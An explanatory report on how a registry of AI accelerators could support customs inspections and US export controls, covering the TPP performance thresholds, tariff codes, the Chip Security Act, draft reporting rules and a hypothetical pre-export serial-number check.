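# Customs inspection and seizure of undeclared AI accelerators

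## What a chip registry is and what customs would do with it

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The United States restricts exports of the more powerful accelerators, chiefly to keep them out of China, but smugglers have moved some there. One proposed response is a chip registry, an official database with a record of each accelerator's identity, holder and location. Holders and sellers would have to update the record whenever a chip changed hands, moved, was sent for repair or was scrapped. No government appears to run a general registry of this kind today.

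A registry is only a list, so someone has to compare it with the actual hardware. Customs services can do this because a border is one of the few places where officials can routinely open a box. Officials usually need an invitation to inspect a server once it is inside a foreign data centre. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the difficulty to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he concedes that computers with Nvidia chips reached China, denies that the company knowingly diverted any, and attributes the leak to "our customers' customers' customer".

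### The hardware and its journey

Accelerators ship in several forms. A card plugs into a slot in an ordinary server; the H100 card is about 27 centimetres long and fits in a backpack. A module is a bare board that bolts onto a special baseboard, and the standard AI server has eight modules on one baseboard. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. Newer systems ship as full racks, such as the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 accelerators in a cabinet weighing more than a tonne. "One unit" on an invoice can therefore mean 1, 8 or 72 accelerators, so the number of accelerators in a registry will not match the number of boxes on a customs declaration unless someone converts one to the other.

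AI chips come from a few manufacturers but reach customers through many sellers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory, while only three firms make the memory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes some customers buying directly from chip designers, others from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and others through a handful of large distributors, which sell on to small resellers around the world.

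A hypothetical example shows where accelerators cross borders and where paperwork is involved. TSMC makes eight accelerators in Taiwan, and a company in California builds them into a server. A data centre in Jakarta buys the server, which changes planes in Singapore on the way. Two years later, the data centre sells it to a company in a third country.

| Stage | Border event | Main papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
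| Modules fly from Taiwan to California | Export from Taiwan, import into the US | Invoice, packing list, air waybill, Taiwanese export declaration, US import entry |
| Builder assembles the server | None | Purchase order, builder's serial-number records |
| Server leaves California | Export from the US | Licence (or the ground for not needing one), end-use statement, export filing, air waybill |
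| Server changes planes in Singapore | Transshipment | Airline manifest, sometimes a permit |
| Server lands in Jakarta | Import into Indonesia | Import declaration, invoice |
| Data centre takes delivery | None | Receiving report, inventory log |
| Data centre sells the server abroad | Re-export under US law, export under Indonesian law | New invoice and waybill, Indonesian declaration, possibly a new US licence |

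The air waybill is the airline's transport document, and the end-use statement is the buyer's signed account of what the goods are for. By the time this server is running, four governments have handled it, and each has its own entry for it, mostly giving a description, quantity and value. The serial numbers are mostly in private records. Nothing links the Taiwanese entry to the Indonesian one, and a registry would add that link.

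### Crossing a border, and who watches

Most customs services developed around imports, because that is where duties are charged. In American law, a re-export is a shipment of US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another, and the original restrictions still apply. Avellar and Grunewald quote US agencies as saying that "the law follows the goods". The restrictions also cover in-country transfers, in which a controlled item moves to a new user within the same foreign country. Customs officers have no occasion to see these transfers, because nothing crosses a border. Transit is passage through a country on the way to another, and it becomes transshipment if the goods change vehicles there. American rules treat goods passing through Singapore to Jakarta as an export to Indonesia, not to Singapore.

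In the United States, two agencies divide the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which items need a licence, grants or refuses licences, and investigates violations. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has the officers at the ports and airports. BIS seldom sees the goods, and CBP, which can inspect them, depends on BIS to tell it what the licence allowed. Germany also splits the work between a licensing office and the customs service, while Singapore's customs service does both jobs.

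Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder enters the details in the Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof of filing. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, BIS, CBP and the Census Bureau can all read these filings, but the public cannot. The export filing is therefore the obvious place to add a registry check. However, it currently has no standard field for each accelerator's serial number, so there would be little to compare with the registry.

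### Where the idea came from

Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird listed a chip registry, backed by inspections, as a countermeasure in a 2023 report on chip smuggling into China for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gave the idea its fullest early treatment in 2024. It proposed that BIS run a registry in which manufacturers would register each high-end chip and later holders would report each transfer.

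Registering chips at manufacture would be much easier than getting transfers reported. Registration needs the cooperation of two or three American vendors, since by Convergence Analysis's count Nvidia and AMD held over 95 per cent of the market. Transfer reporting needs the cooperation of everyone who buys a chip, including a reseller in one foreign country selling to a customer in another. The group found no American precedent for enforcing reports of transfers between two foreign parties. It suggested using the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which the US controls goods made abroad with American technology. Firms that failed to report would risk losing access to future chips. The group expected allies to object to this as overreach, and it thought BIS would need new funds from Congress to run the system. It also considered security features built into the chip, but set them aside as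 hard to implement and probably possible to bypass.

Grunewald returned to the subject in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, which included a draft rule for notifying BIS of chip transactions. By 2026 the emphasis had moved away from a central registry. Avellar and Grunewald list ten ways to check on exported chips that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year, and a central registry is not among them. They think following every chip's full paper trail through so many intermediaries and jurisdictions is infeasible, so they propose tracing a random sample. Even for the sample, they rate document checks as low in effectiveness because documents can be forged and owners can hide behind shell companies.

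Their own account of inspections still makes a fairly good case for a registry. Inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. BIS has quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but those figures total past shipments and do not show what is on site now. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, but foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance as Data Center Validated End Users must keep them and report twice a year. This programme is in effect a small registry, though it covers only data centres that volunteered for scrutiny.

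Customs gets little attention in this literature. Avellar and Grunewald describe a step called customs and logistics reconciliation, in which someone matches the licence application with carrier tracking data, waybills and warehouse receipts. They assign this work to the exporter, an auditor or BIS, and mention CBP only as one of the agencies able to read the filings. Yet location verification, which they rate among the most effective methods, has limited value while chips are in transport or storage. It estimates a chip's location from how quickly the chip responds to servers at known places, so the chip must be running. When it isn't, the alternatives are document checks and inspections by people at the border.

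### Export controls and international agreements

Everything so far concerns one country enforcing its own export rules. A separate body of work wants registries for another reason: if governments agreed to limit the development of the most advanced AI, each would need to know that the others were not hiding computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for such agreements and found a chip location registry in seven. Measures to detect illegal chip trade appear in only two. So nearly everyone who designs these agreements wants the list, and few have written down how to catch what moves outside it. (The comparison groups loosely similar measures together, so the counts show which topics a proposal touches and not how much thought went into them.)

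A registry for export control would differ from one for an international agreement. An export-control registry belongs to one government and can leave out chips that never leave the country. If an American company moves ten thousand accelerators from Texas to Virginia, the export authorities don't need to know. Under an agreement, the same move might matter a great deal, and the other parties would want to know about it. They would also want some reason to believe the American government's entries about American chips. Export control mostly requires the sending country's customs service to check what goes out. An agreement would also require the importing country to confirm that what arrived is what left.

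An agreement would also have to start with the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Under most of the proposed agreements, a country would declare its existing chips when it joined, so the accuracy of the first registry would depend on how honestly countries did this.

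Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export control could serve as a trial run for methods that agreements might need later. That seems right for techniques such as reading serial numbers or measuring response delays, but it is less convincing for the registry itself. The American bill closest to creating a registry leaves out chips in the United States, so that registry could not be used to verify much about the United States.

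### The Chip Security Act

That bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in the House on 15 May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that to export advanced chips, the country needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them.

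Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 to 212, according to Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but a week earlier the Senate had failed, 50 to 46, to get the votes to begin debate on its own. According to a press report of 15 July, reposted as Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), the Act was going into a package of amendments to the Senate bill. By November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described it as already part of the Senate version. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last obstacle inside Congress, gave his approval on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing, and the bills had undergone minimal changes,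 according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At that point the leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

The most recent public text of the proposal, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, would allow a chip registry without creating one. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would oblige the Secretary of Commerce, within a year of enactment, to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent abroad. The term includes location verification, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and periodic confirmation by a trusted American operator that all its chips are accounted for. An exporter could conceivably comply without any tracking software.

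The registry is in a separate clause on enforcement powers, which allows but does not require the Secretary to "maintain a record of covered integrated circuit products" with the location and current end user of each. The Secretary may also require companies to supply the information. US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a working draft from July of that year, has nearly the same words, but would let the Secretary demand information only from holders of an export licence or other authorisation. The difference matters for customs because Huizenga's version reaches anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export of a product going abroad, which is close to the whole chain in the table above.

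Other provisions limit the record. The Act covers products designed or marketed for data centres, leaves out ordinary central processors and network switches, and does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. Huizenga's text also does not mention CBP or the Department of Homeland Security, so if Commerce built the record, customs officers would need a further rule or agreement before they could consult it at a port. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the measure, said before the hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which goes somewhat beyond what the June text would require.

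The bill is nearly the reverse of what Convergence Analysis expected in 2024. The group thought a registration requirement was likely and technical safeguards unlikely, and it doubted that Congress would legislate soon. The bill requires the safeguards, though they may be software or audits, and leaves the registry to the Secretary's discretion. Nvidia has begun building a private counterpart to the registry. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require customers outside the US that rent out computing power to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This record would cover only Nvidia chips held by those customers, and only after the chips have been switched on.

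### What "undeclared" can mean

If a registry existed and customs could consult it, an officer might call an accelerator undeclared for any of three reasons. These differ in how the officer would find out and in whether anyone has broken the law.

- The accelerator is misdescribed to customs. An export filing lists used network switches, and the crate holds two eight-chip AI servers. This is an offence today in most countries and needs no registry.
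- The accelerator is absent from the registry. The filing truthfully lists eight H100 modules, but their serial numbers match no record. They may have been made before registration began, or in a country that takes no part, or someone may have altered the numbers. Unless a law requires registration, the owner has done nothing wrong.
- The accelerator is registered to a different holder or destination. The numbers match a record, and the record puts the chips somewhere else.

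A 2026 case shows how the last of these could arise. US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations, the group filled the approved site with non-working replica servers, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the real ones, which had already gone to China. A registry would still have listed the real servers at the approved site, and an inspector reading the stickers there would have found no discrepancy. It could have been detected only if someone had read the real machines' serial numbers where they crossed a border.

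A registry lets customs catch a missing or mismatched record by comparing numbers, perhaps before anyone touches the crate, but only if the exporter has declared that the crate contains accelerators. A smuggler whose chips would fail that comparison therefore also has a reason to misdescribe them, for example by writing "network switches" on the form. A working registry would probably shift smuggling towards misdescription, which customs can detect only by picking the right crate and opening it.

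## Deciding what must be registered and what the record must say

A registration rule must make clear which accelerators it covers before an exporter can break it. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) proposed a record of export-controlled chips outside the United States and of the computers containing them. Their proposal uses US law's existing definition of controlled chips. The law sorts controlled exports into numbered categories, and the category for advanced chips, 3A090, depends mainly on how much arithmetic a chip can do.

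### The performance threshold

The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP), defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length puts both on one scale. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

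Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. It covers smaller chips that a buyer could link together in large numbers. A chip belongs in 3A090.a, the stricter part of the category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

The table shows this calculation for an H100 module and for the GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming card in Nvidia's 2025 range, using Nvidia's published specifications. Nvidia's headline speeds are for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. The US rule excludes this shortcut, so the speed used under the rule is half the headline figure.

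| | H100 module | GeForce RTX 5090 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headline speed (trillion operations per second) | 3,958 at 8 bits | 3,352 at 4 bits |
| Speed without the shortcut | 1,979 | 1,676 |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = about 15,800 | 1,676 × 4 = about 6,700 |
| Silicon area | 814 mm² | 750 mm² |
| Performance density | about 19.4 | about 8.9 |
| Over the 4,800 line? | Yes, more than three times | Yes |

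So the gaming card is in the category too. 3A090 exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, but only below a TPP of 4,800. Above that, the 2025 text lets exporters of such cards use licence exceptions, but a registry that copied the category would still include the cards. It would need a record for every RTX 5090 abroad, including those in people's homes. The Chip Security Act avoids this by covering only data-centre products. That is probably the right trade-off, though people do run AI models on gaming cards, and sellers have a good deal of control over which uses they market their products for.

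Two rules from 2026 also use total processing performance (TPP). Since January, BIS has considered licences for China case by case if a chip's TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's H200 qualifies. In November, BIS began requiring a licence to supply data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

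The registry should record each chip's licence number as well as its location, because an H200 can now be in China lawfully and its location alone does not show whether anyone smuggled it. If the registry also stored each model's total processing performance (TPP), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could add up the computing power at a site, although it would still not know who was renting it.

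### Why customs needs a product list

Nobody can do this arithmetic at a loading dock. An officer who opens the crate sees a board under a heat sink, which hides the silicon. The officer would have to get the speed from a brochure, and can't tell from inspecting the board whether the seller markets the product for data centres.

Even the factories that make the chips do not have to calculate TPP themselves. Under the 2025 rule, a factory exporting an advanced processor must presume that it falls in 3A090.a. The factory can overcome the presumption with performance figures from a chip designer that BIS accepts, or by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers. For the China licences, BIS also requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before each shipment.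 Since BIS doesn't take an exporter's word for a chip's performance, customs officers can hardly be expected to judge it by looking at the chip and its packing list.

Officers therefore need a list of models and part numbers for which BIS has already done the calculation. BIS has done something similar for whole categories of equipment. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it replaced a catch-all for "any other item" that met the performance limits with a list of the affected product categories.

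A list of models on its own misses each new chip until someone adds it, and Nvidia has a record of designing chips to fit just under American limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), after BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. BIS restricted those in 2023, and Nvidia then announced the H20, L20 and L2.

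One workable arrangement, for example, would keep the formula in the law and the list in an annex that BIS could amend quickly. A manufacturer would have to get a new model classified before selling any. A few companies sell nearly all of these chips, so there would not be many applications. The list could also include chips just below the export threshold, since registering a chip does not stop anyone from selling it.

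### Tariff codes

Customs services already classify goods using the Harmonized System, a numerical code whose first six digits are the same in most of the world. The system does not single out accelerators. Heading 8542 covers integrated circuits, including the processors in cars and washing machines. Heading 8473 covers computer parts, such as memory boards and empty cases. Heading 8471 covers computers, from laptops to AI servers. As it crosses successive borders, the same accelerator can be classified under 8542 as a bare chip, 8473 as a module and 8471 inside a server.

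The US export filing has a field for the export-control category, which is more precise than the tariff code. But Indonesia has no reason to require an American control number on its import declaration, while the tariff code appears in both countries' records.

A dedicated subheading would let customs computers pick out every declared accelerator and require a serial number whenever someone used the code. It would also let governments compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. However, each subheading belongs to a single heading, so accelerators would need at least three subheadings. The World Customs Organization revises the international code only every five or six years, and the next edition, due in 2028, is already settled. Individual countries can add their own digits sooner, but the resulting codes won't match those used abroad.

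In January 2026 the United States put a 25 per cent tariff on imported chips within certain performance limits, with exemptions that include chips for American data centres and for repair, according to Morgan Lewis. For tariffs of this kind, the importer generally enters an extra number alongside the ordinary code, and that number can apply across several headings. A registry could get around the problem of headings by using a similar marker for exports. The marker would do little about outright lies, because smugglers who relabel AI chips as tea or toys, as some have done, would leave it off the declaration.

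### One server, eight modules

The rule must also define what counts as one item. If the registry lists only servers, an owner can remove and sell the modules but keep a chassis whose serial number still matches. An officer who looks up the label on a server's crate won't find a matching record if the registry lists only modules. The registry should therefore record both and link each module to its server. The module's record can include the chip's identity, because manufacturers attach the chip permanently to the module's board.

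Here is how the record of an eight-module server in Jakarta might look after one module has failed. The format and numbers are invented for illustration.

| Item | Serial number | Parent | Holder and place | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server | SV-100 | None | Data centre, Jakarta | In use |
| Seven original modules | MD-001 to MD-004, MD-006 to MD-008 | SV-100 | Data centre, Jakarta | In use |
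| Failed module | MD-005 | None (in SV-100 until 3 March) | Repair depot, Singapore | In repair |
| Replacement module | MD-412 | SV-100 (from 4 March) | Data centre, Jakarta | In use |

In practice, each module would have its own row with its chip number, model, licence and history. A rack such as the GB200 NVL72 would need further levels, because its accelerators sit on boards inside trays.

Replacing a failed module creates two border crossings, one for the new module coming in and one for the failed module going out. If the data centre reports the swap a month later, an officer in Jakarta will find a module leaving the country while the registry still lists it as in use at the data centre, and the return will look exactly like a diversion. The depot may then repair the module and send it to a different customer, or scrap it, and the registry needs an entry for either outcome.

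Failure rates depend heavily on the hardware and how hard its owner runs it, but even a low rate would mean many shipments. If owners replaced one accelerator in 200 each year, Epoch AI's estimated world stock of about 20 million would produce 100,000 swaps and up to 200,000 shipments. Many would stay within one country, but the number of innocent mismatches could still be in the same range as the number of smuggled chips, for which the median estimate in 2024 was about 140,000. To avoid these mismatches, the holder should have to record a repair before the module leaves the building.

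### The draft notification rule

The 140,000 estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). Its appendix contains a draft reporting rule modelled on an existing requirement for thermal imaging cameras. Owners would have to report to BIS when more than 100 items in category 4A090 changed location or ownership within three months, if the change involved a foreign place or company. BIS has not adopted the proposal.

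Category 4A090 covers computers and assemblies containing 3A090 chips. The draft therefore leaves out bare chips. It also leaves out equipment that falls in related categories because of other functions, such as encryption, even though that equipment may contain the same accelerators.

The 100-item allowance is a bigger loophole. Grunewald and Fist cite a smuggler's order of servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or about $50,000 per accelerator. At that price, a company could move 100 modules worth $5 million every three months without a report, or 800 accelerators worth $40 million if each server counts as one item. Smugglers already buy through shell companies, and the draft has no provision for adding up the purchases of related companies. A missing record therefore proves very little to customs, since the consignment may have been small enough not to need one.

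For larger transfers, the owner would send BIS the purchase order, if there was one, and a spreadsheet with a row for each item. The table lists the draft's fields alongside the additional information a border check would need.

| Field in the draft | What customs would also need |
| --- | --- |
| Purchase order | Numbers of the waybill and export filing |
| Serial number | Serial number of the server the module is in |
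| Product name | Part number from an official product list |
| Export-control category | Licence number, or the ground for not needing one |
| Status: declared lost or not | In transit, in repair, stolen, seized, scrapped |
| New owner's name, address and telephone number | A company registration number, since names have variant spellings |
| The same details for whoever owns or runs the new site | Countries of transit, and ports of exit and entry |
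| Expected start and completion dates | Notice before departure, and confirmation of arrival |

The serial number is the best field in the draft. It must be "the most tamper-resistant unique identifier present and inspectable on the device", so a sticker would not qualify if the device had a more tamper-resistant identifier. Reading such an identifier on a machine with no power is a separate problem for inspectors.

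The reporting deadline is the part of the proposal least suited to customs work. Grunewald and Fist describe it as a month, but their draft gives owners until the end of the calendar month after the transfer. An owner who shipped servers on 1 March could report them on 30 April, when they might have been running in another country for eight weeks. A report that late may be good enough for an investigator reconstructing a smuggling route, but customs would need it before the servers left. The draft already asks for expected dates, which suggests that owners could file in advance, so the main change would be to the deadline.

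The rules would also need new wording for transit. The draft defines a location change as any movement from one physical address to another. Read literally, this means a server that spends a night in a Singapore freight warehouse on its way to Jakarta needs one report when it reaches the warehouse and another when it leaves. A single "in transit" entry, with a route and an expected arrival date, would be simpler for the shipper. It would also reveal a server that entered the warehouse and never left.

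The draft also has a gap for lost and scrapped chips. It includes a field for lost items, but only a change of location or ownership triggers a report, so an owner who discovers an empty rack has no clear duty to fill the field in. It has no status for scrapped hardware, so if an owner crushes a module on site, its record stays live. Someone could then put its serial number on a smuggled module and present customs with a valid record. The rule should require a report when an owner destroys an accelerator or finds one missing, and customs should treat the appearance of a scrapped accelerator's serial number at a border as a serious warning.

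### Chips sold before the registry began

The draft applies to exports made on or after a start date. US law distinguishes exports from re-exports, so on a strict reading a chip that left the United States before that date would never enter the record, however often its owners resold it abroad. An officer who found no entry for a chip could not tell whether it had left before the start date or someone had evaded the rule.

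Manufacturers could reduce this problem by giving BIS the serial numbers of accelerators they have already sold. BIS would register these as "holder not yet reported" and give owners a fixed period, perhaps six months, to claim them. After that, nobody could lawfully sell an unclaimed accelerator or send it across a border without first registering it. When customs checked a serial number, an unclaimed entry would point to an old chip with an unknown owner, while a missing entry would suggest that someone had altered the number.

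The November 2026 rule is a precedent for attaching new duties to old chips. Accelerators already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts renting enough of their capacity to Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already doing this got 90 days to obtain a licence. A registry would probably meet more resistance, because it would place a duty on owners who had changed nothing, whereas the rule's duty depends on a change in how the operator uses the chips.

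No claim period works well for chips that have already been smuggled, because their holders would have to incriminate themselves to register honestly. If BIS accepted registrations without asking how the holder got the chips, it would give smuggled goods a clean record that could help them pass the next customs inspection. BIS could instead accept registrations and reserve the right to investigate, but then holders would have little reason to come forward. If one of these chips turned up in a shipment, the manufacturer's list would at least identify its first buyer.

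### Cost, secrecy and American reach

Grunewald and Fist expect reporting to be a small burden for sellers. Large sellers probably track the information already and could automate the reports, and small ones sell few enough chips to file by hand. BIS's estimates for similar paperwork are also low. It expected its January 2025 chip rules to bring 1,704 extra submissions under two licence exceptions, taking 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. But the draft counts a move between two buildings of the same company as a location change, so the heavier burden could fall on foreign data centres that move chips around, rather than on sellers.

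The cost to government is less certain. Convergence Analysis thought in 2024 that BIS would need new money, while Grunewald and Fist say BIS could run their leaner version, in which companies email spreadsheets and BIS puts them in a database, on its existing budget. Ports need a system they can query at any hour, which would almost certainly cost more. In 2025 BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement and six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia.

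Companies may also object that a registry would reveal how much computing power they have and where it is, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. Avellar and Grunewald note that the government already keeps export filings from the public for commercial and security reasons. A registry would be more sensitive because it would put current locations in one place, so sending those locations as email attachments seems unsafe. A customs officer only needs to know whether a particular serial number matches a shipment and doesn't need to see a company's whole inventory.

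Some companies may oppose a registry, however short the form, because they worry about the rules that could follow. Convergence Analysis argues that a registry would not restrict anything by itself and so should do little harm to innovation, but it also names limits on an organisation's total computing power as a possible later rule.

Foreign governments complain instead that the United States would be keeping a list of equipment their companies own on their territory. The United States replies that its law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. Grunewald and Fist argue that foreign resellers would also have a strong incentive to comply, because BIS can fine them, restrict their access to American goods and advise Nvidia to stop supplying them. This incentive is strongest for companies that expect to buy more chips. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS might still need formal agreements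 with other governments to check foreign companies' records.

A better reply would offer foreign buyers something in return. Grunewald and Aird thought a registry could improve market access for exporters, presumably because a government that can see where chips go has less reason to block sales to a whole country. The November 2026 rule already offers a narrow version of this bargain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for shipments to companies headquartered in the United States if certain reporting conditions are met. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes monthly reports from the recipients, while Morrison Foerster puts the duty on the exporter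 or other sender. The United States could extend the same exemption to a Malaysian company that registered its accelerators.

The same rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End-User programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and so ended what was in effect a small registry. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If importing countries kept their own registers and agreed to answer queries about individual serial numbers, American officials could check a shipment without holding a list of everyone else's hardware.

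## Checking a shipment against the registry before it moves

The best time to check serial numbers against a registry is before the shipment leaves, while officials can still stop it. When Grunewald and Aird proposed a registry in 2023, they listed five uses for it, such as choosing chips for random inspection and showing the government where large stocks had built up, but did not include a routine check on outgoing shipments. The United States already has much of what such a check would need, since a carrier may not load cargo until it has proof of an export filing or a stated exemption.

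### What the export filing contains

The Automated Export System (AES) is the Census Bureau's main instrument for collecting export statistics, according to a 2013 Federal Register notice. *Electronic Export Information data elements*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), lists every field. The table compares those fields with what a registry check would need.

| What the check needs | What the filing contains |
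| --- | --- |
| Sender | Name, address and tax number of the US exporter |
| Recipient | Name and address, and whether it is a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller or other |
| Destination | Country of ultimate destination |
| Product | Tariff code, description and export-control category |
| Legal authority | Licence number, or a code for the exception |
| Number of accelerators | Quantity in the tariff code's own unit, so eight servers with 64 accelerators would normally appear as 8 |
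| Which accelerators | Nothing |

AES collects numbers identifying individual products only for used vehicles. BIS could probably add serial numbers for accelerators through its own regulations, because the Census Bureau's rules let other agencies require extra data, but the system would still need reprogramming.

The foreign recipient is also hard to identify, because the filing lists only its name and address, whereas the American exporter has a tax number. Software would have to work out whether "ABC Data Pte Ltd" and "A.B.C. Data Private Limited" are the same company. The recipient also may not be the user. If a foreign reseller buys servers for stock and the exporter doesn't know who will end up with them, the filing names the reseller as the ultimate consignee.

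AES issues a transaction number when it accepts the data, whether or not anyone has looked at the goods. According to the customs regulations in eCFR's *Export Control*, the carrier must have this number 24 hours before loading a ship, two hours before a plane's scheduled departure, or one hour before a truck reaches the border. These deadlines cover cargo that needs no licence or licence exception, and other agencies can set their own for the goods they control. Accelerators often travel by air, and two hours is too short to find out why a serial number doesn't match.

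The regulations also let some approved exporters file after departure, and they provide a substitute code to use when AES is down. A registry rule would have to exclude accelerators from both arrangements, where other rules don't already. Otherwise an exporter could avoid the check by waiting for an outage.

### How the check could work

No country appears to run a check like this on accelerators, so the steps below are hypothetical. In this example, a server builder in California is sending eight servers, containing 64 accelerators, to a data centre in Jakarta.

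1. At least 72 hours before the flight, the builder sends the registry the serial numbers of the servers and accelerators, with the buyer, the destination and the licence number.
2. The registry's software compares each number with its registration record. It returns a result for each one and a reference number for the whole list.
3. The builder's freight forwarder enters the reference number in the export filing.
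4. AES checks with the registry that the exporter, recipient, country, licence and number of servers in the filing agree with the list.
5. If they agree, AES issues its transaction number and the airline can load the servers.
6. The registry changes the records to "in transit". When the servers arrive, the data centre reads the serial numbers and confirms them. If the expected date passes without a confirmation, BIS receives an alert.

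If the serial numbers go to the registry first, AES needs one new field instead of dozens. This also keeps the serial numbers away from officials who only want trade statistics. The builder should be responsible for the list because it has the machines. A forwarder usually copies from a packing list, and the customs regulations let filers report what they reasonably believe when they can't verify information from someone else.

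The results in step 2 would lead to different actions:

| Result | Example | What happens next | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | The builder holds all the accelerators, and the licence names the data centre | The filing goes ahead | Software, though CBP can still inspect the crates |
| Mismatch in a detail | The registry has the buyer's former name | The builder sends evidence and corrects the record | Registry staff at BIS |
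| Mismatch in holder, destination or status | The registry lists one module as scrapped | The shipment waits while BIS investigates | BIS decides whether the export is lawful, and CBP whether to hold the goods |
| No record | The manufacturer never reported the serial number | The manufacturer checks whether it made the chip | BIS |

BIS has to settle the harder cases because it issued the licence and can question the companies, but CBP would need legal grounds to hold the servers in the meantime.

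The rule must also cover what happens if BIS doesn't answer in time. Releasing shipments by default would give smugglers a reason to file when the office is short of staff, but holding them would make exporters wait because of understaffing. A reasonable compromise would be to release shipments with minor mismatches and hold those with more serious ones.

### Comparing the documents

A registry check would work alongside the document checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose. In their proposal, a reviewer would compare the licence with the export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement before the reconciliation with transport and warehouse records described earlier. They think language models could do much of this work using documents that companies upload to a website. BIS already has legal authority for both steps, but it is unclear how systematically the agency uses that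 authority.

The licence for the Jakarta shipment might allow 64 H100s. The filing and the invoice should then list eight servers, and the invoice should show a plausible price. Each server weighs about 130 kilograms without packaging, so the waybill should show at least 1,040 kilograms. The weight is useful because the airline has its own reasons to get it right. The warehouse log should show eight servers arriving, but it only exists after the flight, too late to help decide whether to release the shipment.

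Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks alone would be useful only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. A smuggler who controls both the buyer and the warehouse can make all the documents consistent. Avellar and Grunewald see the practical purpose of the checks as confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

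A registry makes forgery harder because the manufacturer and earlier owners wrote part of the record before the current shipper was involved. One of Avellar and Grunewald's ten methods, asking owners at random to send in particular chips, would require a central registry. They expect the registry would also help BIS find inconsistencies between companies' reports.

A registry check would not stop a shell company that buys accelerators openly, registers them correctly and ships them to an approved address before diverting them. If the diversion in the Super Micro case happened after the first export, as prosecutors allege, a check on that export would probably have found a match.

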